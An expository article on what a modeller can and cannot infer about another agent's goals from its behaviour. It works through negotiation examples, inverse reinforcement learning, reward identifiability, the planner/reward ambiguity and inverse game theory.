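# Treating Other Agents as Black Boxes: What Can and Cannot Be Inferred About a Counterpart's Goals

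## What it means to treat another agent as a black box

In economics, game theory and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm or a program. Agents that bargain, compete or work together can rarely look inside one another. To treat another agent as a *black box* is to know it only through its inputs (what it could observe) and its outputs (what it then did), while its goals, beliefs and program stay hidden. The *modeller* is the agent that observes and forms a model of the other agent, the *counterpart*, which may be a rival or a partner. Economists have tried to infer consumers' preferences from their purchases since the 1930s, and the same problem now arises between programs that trade, play and negotiate with each other.

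### A buyer and an unknown seller

Suppose one program negotiates a supply contract for a buyer and another negotiates for the supplier. Zeng and Sycara (1998) used this case in *Bayesian learning in negotiation* to introduce Bazaar, an early model of negotiation in which agents learn about each other as they exchange offers. The supplier's agent opens at $117. The buyer's agent sees that price and will later see how the supplier's agent responds to its bids. It cannot see what the goods cost the supplier, whether another customer is waiting, or what rule produced the $117.

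The buyer would most like to know the seller's *reservation price*, the lowest price at which it would sell. The general term is *reservation value*, the utility an agent gets without a deal. An agent should refuse any offer worth less to it than that. Suppose the seller's reservation price is $100, the buyer would pay up to $120, and each side knows only its own limit. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and Zeng and Sycara call this range the zone of agreement.

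The reservation price is one of several unknowns that are easy to confuse. The buyer may want to forecast the seller's next action, such as whether the next ask will be $115. More ambitiously, it may want to infer the seller's *policy*, the rule, possibly random, by which the seller turns its observations into actions. A policy covers every situation, including those that never come up. The *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents the seller's goals, such as how it trades price against delivery date. (It is called a *reward function* when it scores single steps and a *payoff function* in games.) The seller's beliefs are a separate unknown. The seller may hold out at $117 because it thinks the buyer is desperate, while a seller with the same utility function but a different belief would have lowered its price. Finally, *acceptability* is whether, or with what probability,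 the seller would agree to a given proposal at a given moment.

A modeller can do well on one of these and badly on another. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs and action probabilities the experimenters could read exactly. When GPT-5.4 was given the opponent's true beliefs, it made the best choice in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. When it had to infer those beliefs from the history of play, its reports had about twice the squared error of a constant guess. The figures are rough, because the first result comes from six matches and the second from a separate run of 24, but the model clearly found using a belief easier than inferring one.

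Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, reviewed models published up to 2014 and found that they all estimate some combination of the counterpart's preferences, bidding strategy, deadline and rule for accepting offers. The simplest models list the offers that the counterpart would probably accept. More detailed ones assign a probability of acceptance to every possible deal or rank the deals as the counterpart would, and the most detailed estimate the whole utility function. A buyer negotiating only over price needs little of this detail, but one looking for combinations of price, quality and delivery date that help both sides needs at least the ranking.

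### Why a seller refuses an offer it would profit from

A seller with a reservation price of $100 gains $4 by selling at $104, but it may have good reason to refuse. Suppose it believes that if it holds out, there is a 60% chance the buyer will raise the offer to $110 and a 40% chance the buyer will walk away. Holding out is then worth 0.6 × $10 = $6 on average, more than the $4 from selling now.

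A distant deadline can have the same effect. Many negotiating programs lower their demands on a fixed schedule, and Baarslag and colleagues give the usual formula. For a seller who opens at $117, has a floor of $100 and values every dollar equally, the ask at time t (0 at the start, 1 at the deadline) is

100 + 17 × (1 − t^(1/e)),

where e sets how early the seller concedes. A common rule for accepting is to take any bid at least as good as the ask the agent is about to make. With e = 0.2, a stubborn tactic known as Boulware, the seller refuses $110 until about 84% of the time has gone. With e = 2, a tactic known as Conceder, it takes $110 after about 17%. Both sellers have the same floor and rank prices in the same way, and for most of the negotiation a bid of $110 succeeds with one and fails with the other.

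The buyer can therefore infer little about the seller's utility from a refusal. A seller that turns down $104 may have a reservation price of $110 or of $50. An acceptance is more informative because, if the seller is rational, its reservation price is at most $104.

Quick concessions are ambiguous too, because they can reflect either an agent's utility or its beliefs. A seller who concedes quickly may be impatient or may fear that the buyer will leave. Baarslag and colleagues point out that an agent who discounts its gains by a factor δ each round makes the same calculation as one who believes the other side will walk out with probability 1 − δ each round.

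### From observations to probabilities

The standard tool for weighing such evidence is Bayes' rule. The modeller starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses about the counterpart before observing it. It multiplies each of them by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In Zeng and Sycara's worked example the buyer considers two hypotheses, a reservation price of $100 and one of $90, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It also assumes that a seller of the first kind asks $117 with probability 0.30 and a seller of the second kind with probability 0.05. After the opening ask of $117, the probability of the $100 hypothesis is

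(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.857.

A buyer who simply bids its estimate of the reservation price would have offered $95 before the ask and offers $98.57 after it.

The jump from 50% to 85.7% depends entirely on the figures 0.30 and 0.05, which reflect the trade knowledge that suppliers typically ask 17% more than their reservation price. But a seller with a floor of $90 who adds 30% also opens at $117. If the buyer faces this seller, the buyer has a *misspecified model*, one whose assumptions exclude the true counterpart, and more data may not correct it. Each contract that this seller opens at $117 multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis by six. After three contracts, the buyer is 99.5% sure of it.

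A more cautious buyer, who assumes nothing about padding, cannot work out the seller's reservation price from opening asks alone, because a high reservation price with little padding can produce the same ask as a low one with a lot. The reservation price is therefore not *identifiable* from opening asks, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not fix it uniquely. If the buyer knows that the padding is between 10% and 30% of the reservation price, an ask of $117 puts the reservation price between $90 and about $106. The reservation price is then *partially identifiable*, meaning that the data narrow it to a set of possible values.

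Bayes' rule also needs a probability for each action under each hypothesis, and if the agent is assumed to be perfectly rational, nearly all of these probabilities are 0 or 1. A perfectly rational seller with a reservation price, or floor, of $105 would never accept a final offer of $104, so a single acceptance would permanently rule out that floor, even if the seller had accepted by mistake. *Noisy rationality* is the weaker assumption that an agent chooses better actions more often but not always. In the usual version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × utility), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If utility is measured in dollars and β = 1, a seller with a floor of $100 accepts the $104 with probability 0.98 and a seller with a floor of $105 accepts it with probability 0.27, so an acceptance favours the lower floor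 by about 3.7 to 1. With β = 0.1 the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.48, so the acceptance is very weak evidence, and the buyer cannot observe β any more than the floor.

### When the counterpart reasons about the modeller

So far the seller has behaved like a machine with a hidden setting, but a real seller may be forming its own model of the buyer. The textbook section *Multiagent Framework* defines nature as an agent that has no preferences and just acts, perhaps at random. It warns strategic agents against treating one another as part of nature.

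Game theory's usual answer is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Suppose the buyer and the seller are dividing the $20 between $100 and $120, and each can either hold firm or yield. If both yield, they settle at $110 and gain $10 each. If only one yields, the firm one gains $15 and the other $5. If both hold firm, there is no deal and neither gains anything. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either side could get $15 by switching to firmness. The equilibria are a firm seller with a yielding buyer, a firm buyer with a yielding seller, and a third in which each side decides by tossing a coin. A seller who repeatedly holds firm may be used to buyers who yield and have no higher costs than other sellers, so a buyer who infers high costs from that firmness could be wrong.

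An equilibrium can also serve as a starting guess about how an opponent plays. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe a 2011 poker method that begins with a model of an equilibrium opponent and gradually shifts it towards the frequencies of the opponent's observed moves.

### What the modeller already knows

Albrecht and Stone's survey predates language-model agents, but its classification is still useful. They define a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the counterpart, and they distinguish seven families. Policy reconstruction estimates the counterpart's action probabilities from its past moves. The simplest version, fictitious play, dates from 1951 and just counts how often each action occurs, while other versions estimate a utility function and predict whatever action maximises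 it. Type-based reasoning starts from a list of complete candidate policies and weighs them by how well they fit the observed actions, much as Bazaar's buyer weighs two reservation prices. It can adapt after a few observations if the true type, or a similar one, is on the list; if not, the modeller can't tell from the probabilities that anything is wrong. Classification attaches a label such as "aggressive" or "defensive". Plan recognition infers a goal by matching actions to a library of plans or a model of the domain. Recursive reasoning simulates what the counterpart thinks the modeller thinks, and so on. Graphical models represent the counterpart's decision process and preferences as a network, and group modelling predicts the behaviour of a whole team at once.

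How much a modeller must infer about a black-box agent depends on what is hidden. *Multi-Agent Intention Progression with Black-Box Agents* (Dann, Yao and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for a fairly mild case, in which the modeller knows the counterpart's goals but not the program it uses to pursue them. In the paper's example, one household agent is programmed to do the laundry, then the vacuuming, then the dishes. It assumes that a second agent will do the chores in the same order, so it expects the sink to be free for preparing lunch. But the second agent starts with the dishes, so the sink is in use. The paper proposes that the modeller keep only the orderings in its own program that the tasks require, where one step makes the next possible, and plan for anything the counterpart might do within those limits.

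Dann and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with two agents and six goals each, and averaged the results over 500 random sets of tasks. Allied agents that knew all of each other's goals achieved 11.5 of the 12 goals with the looser model, and 10.2 when each assumed that the other ran a copy of its own program. Agents with the looser model and no knowledge of each other's goals achieved 7.2. In this set-up, knowing the goals raised the score more than having the looser model of the program. The conditions were favourable, though, because the counterpart's true program always fell within the orderings that the looser model allowed, and both agents had the same set of actions. The researchers left inferring unknown goals to future work.

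In a negotiation, much more about the counterpart is usually hidden. Both sides know the rules of exchange and the possible deals, but the counterpart's utility function, reservation value and policy are private, and often its deadline is too.

### Predicting behaviour and explaining it by goals

A modeller can try to predict a counterpart without referring to its goals. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models records of how 75 hidden game-playing programs behaved and asked them to write programs that would make the same moves. The models could also write opponents to draw out informative behaviour, but they could not place the hidden program in a state of their choosing. They closed between 34% and 72% of the behavioural distance between a simple starter program and the target. Rahmani and colleagues asked for code partly because behaviour may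 come from routines, heuristics and special exceptions, which a utility function describes badly. They scored the copies on new games but against opponents from the same pool, so the result concerns prediction in familiar kinds of situation.

Outside such situations, a record of behaviour soon gives little guidance. A buyer may have learned that the seller opens at $117 and comes down a dollar a round on orders of a hundred units, but the record contains no order for a thousand units delivered in winter. A buyer who knew the seller's costs, and how the seller weighs price against delivery, could work out a likely response to such an order. Albrecht and Stone make the general point that observed actions are hard to extend to new situations when the modeller does not know the counterpart's preferences.

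The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. An observer assumes that the thing is rational, attributes wants and beliefs to it, and works out what it would do. *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, applies the idea to a plant. An observer might predict the plant's behaviour by attributing to it the aim of getting as much light as possible. The observer need not suppose that the plant contains a goal. A utility function can likewise summarise a seller's choices without appearing in the seller's code.

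*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Much of its appeal comes from the hope that goals transfer to new situations better than habits do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the method, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

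That argument holds for the true reward function, but the modeller has only an inferred one. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) illustrates the difference with a person who demonstrates how to bake a cake. If a robot will work in the same kitchen, any reward function that reproduces the demonstrated behaviour will do. A different kitchen may have new options, and two reward functions that led to the same behaviour in the first kitchen can lead to different behaviour there.

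The same problem arises with the seller. It may refuse everything under $100 because the goods cost it $100, or because they cost $80 and another customer has offered $100. The buyer sees identical refusals in both cases until the other customer drops out, and then only the seller whose goods cost $80 will take $85. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward function inferred in one environment is not generally guaranteed to be accurate in another, even if the two are very similar.

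## Theory: why one agent's behaviour does not fix its goals

A modeller who could watch an agent forever, in every situation the agent can meet, would learn its policy exactly but might still not know what the agent wants. This is true even of an agent that acts alone and hides nothing, the only kind considered here. Several agents responding to each other create further ambiguity.

### Many rewards, one policy

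Most of the theory uses a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

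In 2000 Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and label the actions so that the observed agent always takes action 1. The condition, as Fischer (2012) gives it, is

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

P₁ and Pₐ are the matrices of transition probabilities under action 1 and action a, I is the identity matrix, and R lists the reward of each state. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an agent that always takes action 1. The condition therefore requires that no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. A constant reward always satisfies the condition, because it makes every state equally valuable and therefore every action optimal.

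To choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, Ng and Russell picked one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule gives a single answer, but the behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer that reward to the others that fit.

A modeller might rule out constant rewards by hand. *Potential shaping* is harder to dismiss. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

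R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this addition to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The added terms cancel because the agent gains γ times a state's potential when it arrives, then loses that potential when it leaves one step later, and the extra step of discounting multiplies the loss by γ too. Over an endless run, only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change.

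Suppose a supplier's warehouse is either stocked or empty. When it is stocked, the supplier can hold or sell, and selling empties it. When it is empty, the supplier can restock or wait. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potential be 10 for a stocked warehouse and 0 for an empty one. Shaping then turns the "profit" reward below into the "shopping" reward.

| State and action | Profit reward | Shopping reward |
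|---|---|---|
| Stocked: sell | 10 | 0 |
| Stocked: hold | 0 | −1 |
| Empty: restock | −4 | 5 |
| Empty: wait | 0 | 0 |

The profit supplier earns $10 on a sale and pays $4 to restock. The shopping supplier gets no reward from selling, enjoys buying and mildly dislikes having a full warehouse. Both sell whenever they have stock and restock whenever they have none. Under either reward, the long-run value of selling is 3.37 higher than that of holding, and the long-run value of restocking is 2.63 higher than that of waiting. A Boltzmann-rational supplier with β = 1 would therefore sell 97% of the time when it has stock and restock 93% of the time when it has none, whichever reward it had, so its mistakes would not reveal which one it was.

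### What different kinds of behaviour leave open

Joar Skalse and co-authors have turned such examples into a general framework. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Behaviour cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same policy under the model, so even a modeller with unlimited data learns only which group of indistinguishable reward functions contains the true one. The framework describes each group by the transformations, such as potential shaping, that turn one member into another.

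*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the groups for the most common behavioural models. Related theorems cover evidence other than policies. In the table, a trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions.

| What the modeller observes | What unlimited data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that mixes equally among all the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
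| Boltzmann-rational policy, β known | Potential shaping; shifting an action's reward between its possible next states while keeping the average the same ("redistribution") |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards of steps that cannot occur |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons, plus multiplication by a positive number |

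A noisy agent can reveal more about its goals than a perfect one. A perfect supplier sells whether the price is $10 or $100, while a Boltzmann-rational supplier sells more reliably at $100, so its error rate indicates how much it cares about the sale. This works only if the noise depends on the stakes. An agent that picks at random on a fixed 5% of occasions and otherwise follows its best policy reveals no more than an optimal one. If the modeller does not know β, it also cannot infer the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the behaviour the same.

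The leftover ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the observed behaviour leads to the same answer to the modeller's question. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A Boltzmann-rational policy leaves only some of these differences undetermined, so it fixes the agent's whole ranking of policies in the environment where the modeller observed it. A modeller that wants to run this warehouse on the supplier's behalf does not need to know whether the supplier likes profit or shopping.

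A new environment can make the ambiguity harmful, as in the earlier example of the robot in a different kitchen. Suppose every order the supplier has placed so far has arrived, so the reward for ordering and receiving nothing has not affected any of its choices. That reward could be −4, or +20 if the supplier has good insurance. Once two thirds of deliveries go missing, the uninsured supplier stops ordering and the insured one continues.

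### Observing the agent under different conditions

The profit and shopping rewards are hard to tell apart because the supplier's behaviour depends on both what it gets now and what it expects later. Changing how much the future counts can reveal which reward it has. If γ falls to 0.25, a $10 sale next period is worth only $2.50 to the supplier now. With the profit reward, it will therefore not pay $4 to restock and leaves the warehouse empty, while with the shopping reward it keeps restocking.

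Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this. Their agent maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for the randomness (entropy) of its choices, which makes it behave much like a Boltzmann-rational agent. The rewards f that fit its policy π are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the next state),

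where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and v can be any function that gives each state a number. Whichever v the modeller picks turns out to be the agent's long-run value under the resulting reward, so behaviour in one environment says nothing about v. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, since the probabilities in each state sum to one, and n numbers remain free. The warehouse has four rewards, two independent probabilities and two free numbers.

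Suppose the modeller observes policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or in two environments with different transition probabilities. Each policy gives a separate equation, and f must be the same in both. If the conditions differ enough, the two equations determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward, which never affects behaviour in this setting. In the warehouse, any two different discount factors are enough.

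Cao and colleagues checked this numerically on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They gave the fitting procedure the exact policy for a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and ran it from six random starting points. It reproduced the policy almost perfectly but still got the reward wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about a tenth the size of the earlier ones.

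The theorem requires the modeller to know λ, both discount factors and all the transition probabilities, and to be sure that the reward did not change along with the conditions. If the two conditions are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

With only one environment, a modeller can sometimes narrow down the reward by assuming what it depends on. Suppose the supplier cares only about whether the warehouse is full, not about its own actions. Cao and colleagues show that one policy can then fix the reward up to a constant. In this case the modeller can also test the assumption. A supplier that preferred a full warehouse would tend to hold its stock, and one that preferred an empty warehouse would tend not to restock. No reward of this kind produces a supplier that sells 97% of the time and restocks 93% of the time, so the modeller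 can reject the assumption.

### When the modeller does not know how the agent plans

The discussion so far has assumed that the modeller knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. But people forget things, misjudge odds and put things off, and programs have bugs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore describes an agent as a reward function paired with a *planner*, the procedure, sensible or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. The modeller sees only the resulting policy.

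A shopper who picks brand A over brand B every week may prefer A. She may also prefer B but pick A by mistake, perhaps because she mixes up the labels, or she may have no preference and take A from habit. If all three explanations predict her choices with certainty, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, even after a thousand weeks of observations.

A modeller that can change the conditions can learn a bit more. If A's price doubles and the shopper switches to B, she was not taking A blindly. But "take A when it is cheap and B when it is not" is also a habit, and a modeller can always write a longer habit that matches whatever she does. Mixing up the labels is a specific mistake that a blind tasting would expose. But no change of conditions can distinguish an ordinary shopper from one who wants the exact opposite of everything she seems to want, including higher prices,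 and reliably picks what is worst by her own standards, because both make the same choices in every possible shop.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is trivial because one such planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Observing behaviour in a second environment identified the supplier's reward, but it need not help here, because the planner is unknown in every environment.

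This ambiguity is a serious problem for a modeller that acts on the agent's behalf. If the modeller assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible. The problem is smaller for a modeller that only wants to predict whether the agent will accept an offer. Accepting is itself an action, so two planner-reward pairs with the same policy predict the same answer to every offer. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the argument, compares this with two theories that make identical predictions, whose relative probability never changes and which are equally good for prediction. Which pair is correct does matter to a negotiator looking for a deal that leaves the other side better off.

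The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Given any pair that fits, one short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. But some silly pairs are hardly any longer than the policy:

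- a planner that always outputs this policy, with a reward of zero (the habit);
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that grabs the lowest immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed.

These explanations are about as simple as possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the true pair, whatever it is, also gives a pair that produces the same behaviour, and this adds little more than two minus signs to the description.

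Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is longer than the silly ones because it has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how bad they are, and the policy does not contain that information. People do not even agree on which actions are mistakes. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky found that participants differed over which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that the sensible pair is longer is a conjecture, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because even a sensible pair of the minimum length would be no shorter than the silly ones.

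The argument is weaker on the choice of programming language. Program length depends on the language, so one could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. A critic might answer that human concepts work like a specially designed language, one in which wanting something and going after it has a short description. That may well be true, but then the answer comes from those concepts, which the modeller did not get from watching this agent.

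### How much an assumption about rationality restores

People infer what others want all the time, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and hope that a minimal set of such assumptions, with enough data, will let a modeller infer the rest.

If the modeller assumes only that the shopper picks her preferred brand more often than not, a long run of A's shows that she prefers A, even if the modeller doesn't know how often she slips. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality with exponential discounting, it recovers the earlier results, including the agent's complete ranking of policies.

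However, the shopper's choices cannot make the modeller surer of her preference than it is of the assumption that she usually picks the brand she prefers. Suppose the modeller gives that assumption a 99% probability and gives 1% to her usually picking the other brand, with slips equally rare in both cases, and starts out undecided about which brand she prefers. If she picks A every week, the modeller will be 99% sure that she prefers A after a thousand weeks, and still 99% sure after a million.

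A harder test is to keep the noisy rationality but change how the agent weights future rewards. Exponential discounting, the γ^t used so far, is the only kind that keeps preferences consistent over time. Extensive behavioural research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt).

Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits +30. Instead of buying or exercising, a person can go home for a reward of 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset. Once she has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Someone who does not foresee this buys a membership and never uses it. A modeller that assumed she was an optimal agent with exponential discounting would have to conclude that she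 likes buying an unused membership at least as much as not buying one.

Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, its behaviour may not contain enough information to identify the policy that is best for it, even if the modeller knows the agent's discounting rule.

In the gym example, a person who foresees her own later choices and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 buys a membership 39% of the time under the rewards above and, once she has one, exercises 27% of the time. Both percentages stay the same if the rewards change to −0.46 for buying, −4 for exercising and 6 for enjoying the benefits. But from the outset, buying and exercising is worth 1 to her under the original rewards and −0.46 under the new ones, so she would be glad if someone held her to the plan in the first case and should stay at home in the second. If she had discounted exponentially at a known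 rate, the two percentages would have been enough to determine whether the plan was worthwhile to her.

A modest assumption lets an observer infer much about an agent's goals when the options are available at the same time and their consequences arrive together. The assumption is less reliable when the agent has to weigh the present against the future, as any agent does when deciding whether to hold out for a better offer.

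### When the modeller knows the goal but not the beliefs

A modeller that knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new situation if the agent's beliefs are hidden. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem under conditions that favour the modeller. The modeller sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility. The agent maximises expected utility and is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the modeller observes it. Only the agent's *world model*, its picture of what causes what, is hidden.

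In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Each patient has a blood-pressure reading of 0 or 1 and belongs to one of five equally common kinds, which nobody can observe. The hospital then asks the AI to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes the reading at 1. The table shows who recovers in the usual population, and who would recover on the second drug according to two world models, M and N. Each entry gives the result on treatment 0, then on treatment 1.

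| Kind of patient | Usual reading | Usual recovery (0 / 1) | Reading fixed at 1, model M (0 / 1) | Reading fixed at 1, model N (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

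Both models fit the usual data perfectly. They disagree only about what would happen to patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5 with a reading of 1, and those data contain no such patients. An AI with model M gives the new patients treatment 1, and an AI with model N gives them treatment 0. More records from the usual population would not reveal which model the AI has.

The data do limit how strongly the AI can favour either treatment. Bellot and colleagues define the *preference gap* as the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the agent's own model. In the usual population, 40% of patients already have a reading of 1. All of them recover on treatment 1 and half of them on treatment 0, so they contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the gap in favour of treatment 1. Outcomes for the other 60% are unknown. At one extreme, all of them would recover on treatment 0 and none on treatment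 1, and at the other extreme the reverse, so they can shift the gap by up to 0.6 either way. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The modeller could rule out one treatment only if the lower bound for the other were above zero, and neither is. Without any data both bounds would be −1, so the behaviour narrows the range of possible gaps but not enough to rule out either treatment.

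An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the modeller can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better under every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the modeller can rule out every decision but one. The two definitions are equivalent when the agent is choosing between two treatments, but if there are ten, weak predictability might exclude one dangerous treatment and leave nine possible.

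How much the modeller can predict depends heavily on how common the new condition was in the old data. Suppose 80% of the usual patients had a reading of 1, with the same recovery rates among them as before. Treatment 1 would then lead by 0.4, and the 20% of patients in doubt could reduce that lead by at most 0.2. Treatment 1 would still be ahead by at least 0.2, so the modeller could be certain that the AI would prescribe it.

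This certainty requires a precise description of what has changed. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure is different, the modeller cannot rule anything out, whatever the data.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions about the agent in the original example, which lowers the bounds.

| What the modeller assumes | Gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least | Gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least |
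|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about the usual population are exactly right, and its goal is recovery | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a hidden goal, which it counts as met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a hidden goal with no known link to recovery | −1 | −1 |

An agent that overlooks small differences in utility is also harder to predict, because the lower bound then has to exceed the smallest difference the agent reliably notices. Observing a grounded agent in several environments tightens the bounds, much as a second environment narrows the set of possible rewards.

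Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, whatever data we have. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the result would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that whether an agent believes its decisions are fair in this sense cannot be inferred from its behaviour. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the agent's behaviour is always consistent with any expected difference between the two cases within an interval of length 1 that includes zero.

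Hidden beliefs can decide a negotiation in the same way. Suppose a supplier has always received large orders in months when its warehouse was full, and the buyer knows exactly how much profit the supplier makes. The supplier may think that a full warehouse attracts orders, or that the busy season causes both. If the buyer offers to keep the warehouse full all year in return for a lower price, the supplier's answer may depend on which it believes, but its past behaviour could fit either belief.

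## Theory: inferring payoffs when several agents respond to each other

An agent that deals with others acts on its own payoffs and on what it expects the others to do, and those expectations depend on which of several possible equilibria the group has settled into. For example, two shops may both keep their prices high because each has loyal customers and would lose money on a price cut whatever the other did. Or each may want to undercut the other but expect the other to match any cut. A modeller who sees only the prices has to separate the shops' payoffs from their expectations.

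*Inverse game theory* studies which payoffs could have produced the equilibrium behaviour a modeller observes. Payoffs that are all zero fit any behaviour, just as a constant reward does for a single agent. Interaction between agents adds ambiguities that remain after the modeller excludes such cases.

### One equilibrium fits many games

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting stag, which requires both of them, and hunting hare. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses a version in which each hunter gets 3 if both choose Stag, 1 if both choose Hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing Stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Hare.

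Suppose a modeller sees both hunters choose Stag every time and knows that this is an equilibrium, but does not know the payoffs. The modeller can conclude that each hunter gets at least as much from Stag as from Hare when the other chooses Stag. This gives one inequality per hunter and does not constrain the other payoffs. The table shows the true game and two others that Freihaut and Ramponi give as consistent with the observation. Each entry lists hunter 1's payoff, then hunter 2's.

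| Hunter 1 / hunter 2 | True game | "Stag is always best" | "Clash over hare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag / Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag / Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare / Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare / Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | Both Stag; both Hare | Both Stag | Both Stag; either hunter alone on Hare |

If hunter 2 came to expect hunter 1 to choose Hare, it would switch to Hare in the true game but stay with Stag in the other two games. The modeller cannot infer from its record of joint stag hunts whether hunter 2 would switch.

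The third game fits only because a hunter gets exactly 2 from either action when the other hunts stag. A modeller who assumes there are no ties can exclude that game but still can't distinguish the first two.

Two hunters who always choose Hare may still have the payoffs of the true game. Each chooses based on what it expects the other to do, like the seller who holds firm because buyers usually yield, so their choice does not show that they prefer hare.

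Finding payoffs that fit can also be computationally hard. Kuleshov and Schrijvers introduced the term "inverse game theory" in 2015. According to Freihaut and Ramponi's summary of that work, efficient algorithms exist for some games when the modeller knows their structure, but the problem is NP-hard when the structure is unknown.

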